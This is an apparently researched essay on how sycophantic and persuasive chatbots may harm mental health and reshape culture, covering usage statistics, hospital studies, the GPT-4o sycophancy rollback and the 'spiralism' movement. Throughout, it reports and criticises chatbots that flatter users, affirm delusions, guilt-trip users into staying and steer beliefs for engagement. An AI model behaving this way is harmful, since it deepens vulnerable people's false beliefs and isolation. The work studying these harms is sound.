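Affirmation is the easiest step to strengthen. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were 13% more willing to return to a chatbot that had approved of their behaviour. If a company selected its chatbot's replies by how likely users were to come back, the chatbot would probably become more approving, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

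A more persuasive AI could raise a user's confidence more with each affirmation. The chatbots in the spirals mostly praised and elaborated, whereas the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If each well-argued reply tripled the odds a user gave to the suspicion, instead of doubling them, the user's confidence in it would rise from 10% to 96% after five replies, instead of to 78%.

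An AI system that learned which suggestions led to the longest conversations might steer users towards dramatic ideas, like a cosmic discovery, because these give them more to talk about than routine work. It might also learn to compete with users' friends. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit which found that five of six companion apps already used emotional manipulation when people said goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty, and that this kept them engaged for longer.

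The greatest difference between a sycophantic chatbot and a deliberate persuader would be who chooses the belief. A sycophantic chatbot follows the user, so the resulting delusions vary from user to user. A deliberate persuader would push towards a particular conclusion and would sometimes have to disagree with the user to get there, which would lose it some of the goodwill that flattery earns. It could try to keep that goodwill by praising the person while steering the conclusion. It is unknown whether this would work on someone who began with no leaning towards the belief, and persuading such a person is the part of the problem that would require real super-persuasion.

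Moderate flattery would probably work better for such a system than extreme flattery. Kirk and colleagues found that moderately warm models were the most appealing and created the most attachment, while very warm ones put people off. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot that agreed some of the time was more dangerous to informed users than one that always agreed. Optimisation might therefore lead to moderate flattery, which users and regulators would find harder to notice.

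## How common the mental-health harms are

A few hundred documented cases don't show that a population's mental health is getting worse. Mass deterioration would mean that more people develop psychosis or depression, die by suicide, or become unable to manage work and relationships than would have done so without AI. The number of extra cases in a year would be

users × (yearly risk with AI − yearly risk without AI).

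AI companies know roughly how many users they have and have begun to estimate how many show signs of mental illness. It is much harder to find out how many would have shown those signs without a chatbot. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they have to estimate it from a comparison group, which most published counts don't have.

### What AI companies have counted

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI wrote detailed guides to how users in different kinds of distress talk, checked them with outside clinicians, and used them to look for such conversations in ChatGPT's traffic. It estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT.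 Some users were in more than one group.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at more than 800 million. Of 800 million people, 0.07% is about 560,000 and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

These numbers do not measure harm caused by AI. They include people who were already manic before opening ChatGPT and people whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a doctor, and do not separate them from people who became manic after weeks of flattery.

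Many of the flagged users may also be well. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system produces some false alarms, which matter a great deal when the condition is rare. If 0.02% of users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the system caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, it would flag about 0.07% of users, and nearly three-quarters of those would be false alarms. OpenAI published no error rates with its estimates. Its system will also have missed people who hid their symptoms. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) point out in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that nobody has independently verified the figures.

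The figure of half a million people with signs of psychosis or mania is also less surprising given how common these conditions are. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300. A random sample of 800 million people would include about 2.7 million with schizophrenia, and others with bipolar disorder or another cause of psychosis.

We can't tell whether ChatGPT's users are more or less likely to plan suicide than other people. US government surveys find that more than 1% of adults make a suicide plan in a given year, while OpenAI's 0.15% is for a single week. The yearly figure for ChatGPT's users could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same users show signs every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if different users do each week. The survey rate falls within that range.

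### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for a broader kind of harm. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom worked there, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment". One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

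Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude repeatedly agreed with users that family members or intelligence services were conspiring against them. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values by following Claude's advice or sending messages it had drafted, and they often regretted it at once.

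The researchers calculated that if a chatbot behaved like Claude and had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Other chatbots could have quite different rates, and a service that people used mainly for company or personal advice might have a much higher overall rate. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of Claude's use.

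The study counted conversations, not people, so one user who returned 20 times could appear 20 times. The researchers also could not check what users told Claude about their lives. When Claude called someone's partner abusive, it may have been right. But people who later regretted taking its advice may never have come back to say so, which is why Sharma and colleagues think they undercounted actual harm.

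The ratings are approximate. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every moderate case as severe would pass it. Even an accurate count would not measure how many people are ill, because plenty of people hold false beliefs without having a mental disorder.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with at least a moderate risk became more common, particularly from about June 2025. This was partly because people talked more about personal matters, but the risk also rose within those topics. The people giving ratings may have changed too, because as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users complain about them and emotional conversations make up more of the remaining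 ratings.

### Health records

Health records have the advantage that a clinician has assessed the patient. Olsen and colleagues searched Danish patients' notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found these words in the notes of 126 patients. They judged that chatbot use might have made the illness worse in 38 of them. Fortune (2026) reported that the whole group numbered nearly 54,000, so the 38 were about 0.07% of it. The most common problems were delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their condition or to feel less lonely.

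For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot, much like patients a century ago who believed a machine was influencing them.

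Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases. They judged that it had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, or about one in 72,000 of the hospital's mental health patients.

For 17 of the 28, this was their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than among patients who had used AI harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. But clinicians may also ask more questions when someone first becomes psychotic, which would make them more likely to hear about a chatbot.

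| What researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users in a week | 0.07% |
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | Claude conversations | 0.076% |
| Chatbot use that may have worsened an illness | Danish psychiatric patients over almost three years | 0.07% |
| Psychosis that worsened with chatbot use | Vanderbilt mental health patients over more than three years | 0.013% |

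The first three rates are almost identical, but only by coincidence, because they are shares of different things. OpenAI counted anyone who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause, whereas Bergson and colleagues counted only patients whose clinicians had linked their psychosis to a chatbot. Neither figure is therefore evidence for the other, although Bergson and colleagues wrote that theirs "converges with" OpenAI's.

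The hospital figures could be too low, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, or too high, because some patients might have got worse anyway. The Vanderbilt clinicians began their search after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), so their hospital may have more cases than a typical one.

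### Surveys of AI use and depression

Depression is common enough to study with an ordinary survey. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. About one in ten used AI every day, and 32.0% of these daily users had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. Daily users had about 30% higher odds of such symptoms after adjustment for age, income, education and similar differences.

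The link appeared for personal use of AI but not for use at work or school. It was clear among people aged 25 to 64 but not among those aged 18 to 24. The younger group had fewer than 2,000 participants, so the survey could easily have missed a modest link there.

Reverse causation, in which depression leads people to use AI rather than AI use causing depression, could explain the whole difference. If AI had no effect on mood, but 12.5% of depressed people used it daily compared with 9.5% of others, about 32% of daily users and about 26% of everyone else would be depressed, which is almost exactly what the survey found.

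Depressed people might use AI a little more because they are awake at night, have fewer people to talk to, or want advice about how they feel. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026) reports that between roughly a quarter and a half of the people in various surveys use chatbots for their mental health. Perlis and colleagues accept that their results fit reverse causation just as well as harm from AI. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said researchers need to know whether people were asking for emotional advice or just improving their writing.

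In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), the same team tried to find out whether AI use or depressive symptoms came first. They used earlier surveys, from June 2024 to January 2025, which some people had answered more than once. They compared the later symptoms of people who had used AI at least several times a week with those of people who had used it less, with statistical adjustments meant to imitate a randomised trial.

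The frequent users did not become more depressed. Their scores ended up 0.18 points lower on a 27-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. In the spring 2025 survey, daily users had scored about one point higher than people who never used AI. The two comparisons differ, but a one-point effect of AI would be hard to reconcile with the follow-up.

The main weakness is that only 3,109 of the original 19,099 participants, or 16%, answered again. If people who became seriously depressed were less likely to return, the results would understate the harm. The surveys also covered less than seven months, and people may have used AI quite differently in 2024 than they do now.

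Even if daily AI use had caused the whole difference in the larger survey, it would explain very little of the depression in the population. In the survey, 26.5% of participants had at least moderate symptoms. If daily users had been no more depressed than everyone else, the figure would have been 25.9%. An increase of 0.6 percentage points would still affect more than a million American adults, but it would be hard to notice in national statistics.

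### Chatbots that reduce symptoms

Some chatbots improve mental health, at least in trials. The 2022 review *Using Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Ongoing Psychological Interventions for Emotional Problems* found five controlled studies in which people had fewer depressive symptoms after using a tool that included AI. Four more studies found the same improvement but had no control group. They are weaker evidence, because people often join a study when they feel especially bad and would have improved anyway.

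Most of these tools came before modern language models, and many delivered set exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. Trials of them are often small. *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* (Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial with only 75 participants, all students. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (2026) lists possible benefits of two better-known therapy chatbots, Woebot and Wysa, but describes the evidence as preliminary. For newer systems, Perlis and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which a language model trained to discuss mental health symptoms seemed to help.

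These results may not apply to the chatbots most people use. Diel and colleagues note that trials usually involve chatbots built for mental health, with extra safeguards and supervision by clinicians. Most of the reported harm happened when people talked to general-purpose chatbots on their own. Trials also tend to exclude people in crisis, whom a bad reply may harm most.

The trials show that discussing feelings with a machine does not inevitably cause harm, so chatbots could either improve or worsen a population's mental health overall. If they made a tenth of their users slightly less depressed and one in 10,000 psychotic, average mental health would improve while thousands of people became seriously ill.

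### How a small risk becomes a large total

Suppose using a chatbot for a year gives each user an extra one-in-100,000 chance of developing psychosis. That risk is tiny for any one person, but among 800 million users it would mean 8,000 extra cases a year.

If AI caused ten extra cases of psychosis a year in a city with a million users, doctors would probably not notice. If 30 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year anyway, the city would expect about 300 cases without AI, and chance alone typically moves that total up or down by about 17.

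Chance matters less in a larger population. In a country with 60 million users, researchers would expect 18,000 cases without AI and 18,600 with it, while chance would typically change the total by only about 130. But a change in drug use, or in how doctors diagnose psychosis, could easily add or remove 600 cases. To attribute the increase to AI, researchers would need to show that rates rose more among people who used chatbots heavily than among similar people who didn't.

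So there could be a great deal of harm without it showing up in the statistics. This is a reason to be cautious about reassuring averages, but it isn't evidence that the harm exists. The same arithmetic would give 8,000 fewer cases if chatbots lowered the risk by one in 100,000, for example by encouraging people to see a doctor earlier.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbots can change more suddenly than most other influences on mental health. If a company changes its chatbot, all of its users may get worse advice on the same day, whereas a therapist who starts giving bad advice puts a few dozen clients at risk.

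This happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over two days beginning on Thursday 24 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had realised that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

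OpenAI thinks the problem came from several changes that together weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. One was training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

Users' ratings of Claude suggest why training an AI on user ratings is risky. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because the user didn't know it was false. But a company can use ratings without encouraging disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues tested the model that Anthropic used to score Claude's replies in training and found that it neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged such answers.

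OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

We don't know how many people the GPT-4o update harmed, if any, and OpenAI gave no figure. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. If all of them had used the new version and it had seriously harmed one in a million, that would have been 500 people spread across many countries. Few hospitals would have seen more than one of them.

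The update could still serve as a natural experiment, because it started and ended suddenly for reasons unrelated to any user's health. This makes reverse causation much less of a concern. Researchers could compare the same people's chat logs and medical records from before, during and after those few days. However, a delusional spiral can take weeks to develop, so a flaw that lasted less than a week may have done much less damage than it would have over several months.

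The update also can't explain most of the cases in the Vanderbilt records. Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 after OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Bergson and colleagues point out that this model was known for sycophancy. Most of the cases would probably have come after that release even if GPT-4o had been no worse than earlier models, because well over half of the period they searched came after it and many more people were using chatbots by then.

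Central control can also make harm faster to reverse. OpenAI's rollback restored the earlier model for hundreds of millions of people in about a day, which would be impossible with a harmful belief that had spread from person to person. But the company has to notice the problem and want to fix it. A model that users enjoyed and that harmed them more slowly could have stayed in place much longer.

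### Is there a population-wide decline?

Researchers have not detected a decline in any population's mental health that they can attribute to AI. The follow-up surveys are evidence against a large average effect on depression among American adults in 2024. The 2026 literature review *The Parallel Consultation* concluded that existing evidence could not establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

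Studies have not detected a decline in mental health, but this is weaker evidence about rare illnesses than about depression, because few studies could have detected a change in rare illnesses. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, called for studies that follow whole populations over time, which would provide the comparison group that the hospital counts lack. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

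There is also no evidence yet on how super-persuasive systems would affect a population, because the people in these counts and surveys mostly used general-purpose assistants.

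## How AI persuasion could change culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) defines culture broadly, as beliefs, practices, values and all forms of art and media. A culture can change for the worse while everyone in it stays healthy, so medical records can't measure the change. Adding up individual opinions doesn't measure it either. People copy one another, so an idea from a chatbot can reach many people who have never used one. Norms discourage people from voicing some views, so what they say in public can differ from what they think. Schools, courts and professions also teach their standards to newcomers, who may keep them long after the original reasons for them have gone.

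In the 1970s the sociologist Mark Granovetter used an example about riots that works just as well for opinions. In the opinion version, 100 people would all like to voice an unpopular view, but they differ in how many others must do so first. One needs nobody, the next needs one other person, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person speaks, which is enough for the second, and eventually all 100 speak. If the second person had needed two others instead of one, only the first would have spoken, even though the group's average threshold would be almost the same. A lasting shift of a point or two in private opinion could therefore change a culture a great deal or not at all, depending on whose opinions shift.

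### Convergence

If many people rely on a few AI models, their views could grow more alike. This would happen only if the models have similar leanings and influence what their users think.

Experiments on writing assistants support the first condition. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

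Mor Naaman, who worked on that study, then ran two more experiments with other researchers, involving 2,582 people, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* Participants wrote short essays on issues such as the death penalty while an AI offered to finish their sentences. If someone typed "In my view", the AI might suggest a constitutional argument for abolition. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reported that people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. That shift is nearly an eighth of the scale's range, about as far as a whole conversation with a persuasive AI moved people on UK policy.

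About three-quarters of those who had the AI's help thought its suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Naaman told Scientific American that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

People may come to believe what they have written themselves, but this can't fully explain the change in views, because participants who accepted none of the suggestions changed their views too. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how writers who have an assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging the ideas it shows them, which could explain this. Someone who rejects every suggestion has still spent the time thinking about the AI's points instead of their own. Naaman writes down his own thoughts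 before he turns to AI, which should help if this explanation is right. The surveys came straight after the writing, so they don't show how long the changes last.

The researchers in these experiments chose the slant. Ordinary assistants would make a population's views converge only if the models favoured the same ideas without anyone arranging it. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that models from five companies do this to a surprising degree. They gave the models the questions from 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 61 in the magazine *Boston Review*, in which several invited writers had answered the same question. A writer's argument counted as unique if no other writer in the debate made substantially the same one, and a model's argument counted as unique if no other model did.

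| Measure | Human writers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique supporting points among essays with the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Essays that took a strong stance in for-or-against debates | 76.1% | 63.4% |

In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but no longer pursuing sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this. Another of the nine wrote that religious purification rituals are a search for the sacred.

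Asking a model for varied answers helped, but a typical model still produced only about half of the human arguments. Together, the five models produced 98% of the arguments that several humans had made and 68% of those that only one had made. Rare arguments are therefore the most likely to disappear. The gap between humans and models may be smaller in ordinary life, because editors presumably invited these writers to get different views. The comparison also covers only texts, so it doesn't show that readers' or writers' ideas became less varied.

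Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to an AI. The share of essays that were neutral was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on the AI than in the control group, which had no access. But participants chose how much to use the AI, and those with weak opinions may have been the most willing to let it write for them. People who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the control group.

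AI can also change the meaning of a text when the writer has asked only for corrections. Abdulhai and colleagues gave models essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, but a model asked to fix only the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Across the essays, the models' revisions shifted the meaning in the same direction, while the students' own revisions were smaller and more varied.

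AI may already be changing peer review. A detection tool classed 21% of the 75,000 reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 as AI-generated, although the conference had banned such reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI-generated reviews of about 9,000 papers that had received one of each. The AI-generated reviews gave scores one point higher on average. They focused less on clarity and significance, and more on whether other researchers could reproduce the work. Better papers can't explain the higher scores, because both reviews were of the same paper, but reviewers who use AI may be more lenient anyway. If this continues, even researchers who never use AI will learn to write papers that score well in AI-generated reviews.

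Individuals have little reason to resist convergence, because each may gain from it. Suppose ten people are writing essays, each with a different, mediocre argument, and an assistant gives all of them the same good one. Every essay improves, but the number of arguments in circulation falls from ten to one. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a formal model in which a shared assistant can make each writer easier to understand while reducing the variety of language in the population. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a study in which AI increased individual scientists' output and citations but narrowed the range of topics that science as a whole covered.

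Convergence can leave people better informed, for example if assistants led everyone to drop the same false belief. But a mistake the models share would reach everyone at once, and fewer people would be making the unusual arguments that could expose it.

### Fragmentation

Assistants that adapt to each user could have the opposite effect. CFG points out that chatbots can give people different answers to the same factual question, which leaves a society with fewer facts in common. If assistants also defend what each group already believes, the groups could move further apart. The overall average might not change, so researchers would have to measure the gap between groups to detect this.

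Experiments on sycophancy make it plausible that two people in the same quarrel could each consult a chatbot and both become more convinced they were right. There is less evidence that chatbots reinforce users' political views, since ChatGPT's memory of its users barely changed the slant of its answers before the 2026 midterms.

It is also unclear whether flattery would strengthen groups. Members of a party or a church disagree about much, and an assistant that supports each member's version of the group's beliefs might weaken the group. Society could then end up with many private worldviews instead of a few hostile camps.

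AI may make groups seem further apart even if nobody changes their mind. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote a version from the writer's notes, full paragraph or rating of the proposal, and the writer could edit it. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write. On 0–100 scales, they judged the same writers to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when AI had helped. Readers who estimate public opinion from such texts will think other people's views are stronger than they are, and may become more afraid to disagree.

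This seems to contradict the finding that AI makes essays more neutral. The results may differ because the models had different information about the writer's views. In Kim and colleagues' debates, the models had only a question and often hedged. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, they had a rough indication of the writer's view and expressed it more forcefully.

Convergence and fragmentation can therefore happen together. Röttger and colleagues also found that AI-assisted writers seemed more alike on 22 of 29 measures, including emotional tone and apparent social background. Kim and colleagues told the models which position to defend and in whose voice, but the models' supporting points still varied less than the human writers' did. Two camps could reach opposite conclusions using much the same reasoning and style. A theory that allows for both outcomes is hard to disprove, so anyone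 testing it should first predict whether conclusions, arguments or style will become more alike.

### Selection

Some ideas spread because they hold people's attention, whether or not they are true or useful. Engagement-driven feeds already favour such ideas. An idea may also spread because AI systems readily repeat it.

As part of this process, people copy AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs, and 0.3% of the time when it matched. If developers then train new models on what people write after consulting AI, the training data will include some of the earlier models' mistakes.

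Training models to match people's preferences can have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues rated the essays with evaluators meant to reflect what people prefer, which gave higher scores to common arguments than to rare ones, and to AI essays than to human ones. A company that trained its models to score well on these evaluators would make the common arguments even more common.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of an idea that AI systems repeat easily. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, defensive and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted these conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1, will now act like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues consider the actual harm small. Companies now usually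 modify their public models to suppress the character, so developers still have some control over which ideas persist.

### Communities around AI-generated beliefs

The best-known community of this kind formed around "spiralism", a loose set of beliefs about conscious AI, recursion and a sacred spiral. The software engineer Adele Lopez named it in the 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, after looking through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Lopez found almost no sign of it before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April, several weeks before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. Most cases began with GPT-4o.

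In the typical case Lopez describes, a user comes to believe that a chatbot character has "awakened", then posts on its behalf, often using text the chatbot wrote. Some users share prompts, known as "seeds", meant to produce similar characters in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few on a newer model, and about half the attempts worked. In about 30% of cases, according to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, the user and chatbot went on to a larger project, such as a forum or a manifesto. Many of the manifestos were openly intended to get spiralist ideas into future models' training data.

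There is no reliable count of spiralists. The accounts Lopez looked through were only possible cases, not a systematic sample, and one person may run several accounts. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* and Gizmodo both draw on Lopez's essay and a *Rolling Stone* report, so they add less confirmation than separate reports would. Lopez thinks psychosis is the exception among these users and many cases are fairly harmless.

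"Cult" may be the wrong word for spiralism. Experts on cults note that it has no leader and doesn't pressure members, according to Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online*. Lopez compares the characters to parasites, but users who think a chatbot is conscious may post its messages out of misguided kindness, which would not require any strategy by the chatbot.

The beliefs are very similar even among people who use different companies' chatbots. This is partly because people share prompts, but the models probably contribute too. Anthropic reported that copies of Claude that talked only to each other tended to drift towards discussing consciousness and mysticism. The 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied also have recurring themes, including AI sentience, rituals and home-made scientific theories. These cases are much better documented than spiralism because the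 researchers could read the conversations, but there are few of them and the researchers chose people who reported harm.

One of those 19 users developed a conspiracy theory that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs and that its employees had to die. One person's belief isn't evidence of a movement. Spiritual influencers have larger audiences. Belshaw's *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"* quotes a magazine report about a man with 72,000 Instagram followers who asks an AI to consult a mystical record of all events. The report doesn't show how many of his followers believe him.

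People have also formed a community, the Human Line Project, to help users out of these beliefs. It now documents delusional spirals and offers peer support. The project began when a man named Brisson messaged about 25 people on Reddit. Around ten replied, and they reported six deaths or hospitalisations between them, he told Michigan Public (2026). He had looked for people who had posted about bad experiences, so their replies can't show how often such experiences end in hospital.

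### Why humans may have kept culture in check

Kulveit and colleagues connect these developments to a broader argument about how culture stays compatible with human interests. They treat ideas and practices as variants that compete to spread, much as genes do. Some spread because they help people, like recipes or ways of settling disputes. Others spread through coercion or by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and nothing guarantees that the helpful ones will spread more widely.

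Until now, though, every idea has needed people to hold it and pass it on. Communities with useful practices tended to prosper and spread them, while communities with ruinous practices tended to lose out to others, and their practices disappeared with them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a "guardrail", though an imperfect one. People also steer culture deliberately, through education, criticism and content moderation.

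AI could weaken this check because it can create, choose and spread ideas itself. Suppose a belief makes people withdraw from friends and work, so that each believer persuades only 0.8 others on average before they stop spreading it. After ten rounds, 1,000 believers would shrink to about 107. If AI accounts kept promoting the belief and won another 0.4 converts per believer, each round would be 1.2 times as large as the last, and the 1,000 would grow to about 6,200 even though the belief was just as harmful.

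A second concern is speed. Societies gradually learn to recognise new dangers, as they did with spam email. If AI systems can invent and test ideas much faster than people learn to resist them, harmful ideas could spread widely first. People might still adopt these systems willingly, because they offer cheap entertainment and endless patience, and because they become harder to avoid once friends and colleagues use them.

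The argument doesn't depend on any AI being super-persuasive or seeking power. In its milder version, human culture flourishes but loses influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, though their communities are marginal within modern states. In the extreme version, AI systems make culture mainly for each other, and people can neither understand nor benefit from it.

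This is an argument about how culture works, with a few illustrations, and its historical part is open to question. Competition between groups did little to protect people whom a successful society oppressed. Slavery, for example, lasted for centuries in societies that outcompeted their neighbours. If competition never gave much protection, losing it would matter less, and deliberate steering of culture would matter more.

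Spiralism supports only part of the argument. Chatbots generated the ideas and wrote many of the posts, but people still had to paste them in, and one Reddit user joked about being used as a copy-and-paste bot. Moderators of ordinary forums quickly removed the posts. The need for people to post and the moderation both limited how far spiralism could spread. AI agents with their own accounts would rely less on people to post for them, but moderators might still remove their posts.

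### Free choice and earlier media panics

One objection is that people still choose what to adopt. Abdulhai and colleagues gave 55 essay writers access to an AI, and 12 refused to let it write any of their essay. If Hugo Mercier is right about how vigilant people are, they would also reject most ideas that conflict with their beliefs, however often a machine repeats them.

Röttger and colleagues' results show that people can accept changes they dislike even when they are free to reject them. Most writers did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. Yet they edited the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, usually because they thought it expressed their opinion better. Warnings about the distortion didn't change this. Writers may have decided that clearer prose was worth some distortion, which would be a reasonable choice for each of them.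 But the combined effect, which nobody chose, is that readers misjudge what the public thinks.

A second objection is that people have often exaggerated the effects of new media. Critics once warned that novels, comics and television would corrupt the young. Social media has caused similar alarm, yet CFG acknowledges that pooled studies find only a small and inconsistent average link with depression in adolescents. CFG replies, as it does about the chatbot trials, that averages hide severe harm to particular people. Someone could use this reply to defend almost any claim of hidden harm, so it is more convincing when it comes with a prediction about who will be harmed and how.

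Kulveit and colleagues would answer that earlier media only carried what humans made, whereas AI could replace people at every stage. For the most part, it hasn't done so yet. People who use today's writing assistants still decide whether to keep the text, so the record of past panics about new media is a fair guide to the assistants' near-term effects, but a poorer guide to a culture that AI systems largely run themselves.

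### How illness and cultural change could reinforce each other

Someone in a delusional spiral with a chatbot ends up cut off from people who disagree. An online community that treats the delusion as an insight gives that person new friends, who share prompts and explain away doubts. The community's posts attract others, including some who are already unwell. As more people say in public that their chatbot has awakened, the claim sounds less strange, and families may wait longer to look for help.

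This would also make the harm harder to count. Psychiatrists generally don't regard a belief as a delusion if it is normal in the person's culture. A belief that would lead to a diagnosis in an isolated user might not lead to one in a member of an established movement, even if it harmed both equally. Recorded cases could therefore fall even as the belief spread.

Communities can also protect people. A lonely spiralist may do better with human company than with only a chatbot. The cases Lopez came across ranged from suicides to prevented suicides.

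To show that illness and culture reinforce each other, researchers would need evidence that each affects the other. They could compare heavy chatbot users who joined such a community with similar users who didn't, and use dated chat logs and medical records to check whether symptoms worsened before or after joining. They could also test whether people who are becoming ill post more and win more converts than other members. If illness and culture do reinforce each other, then when a platform closes a forum for reasons unrelated to its members' health, both new illness and new converts should fall compared with similar forums that stayed open. If only new converts fell, the forum was probably spreading the belief without making people ill.

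## How people could lose the ability to reason about cosmic resources

Illness and cultural change matter to the concern about cosmic resources only if they damage people's ability to reflect on their values. Nobody has observed AI doing this to a whole society, so the case that it could rests on arguments, with some support from experiments on smaller questions. That is common for risks of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for policymakers, notes that evidence on risks from future AI capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

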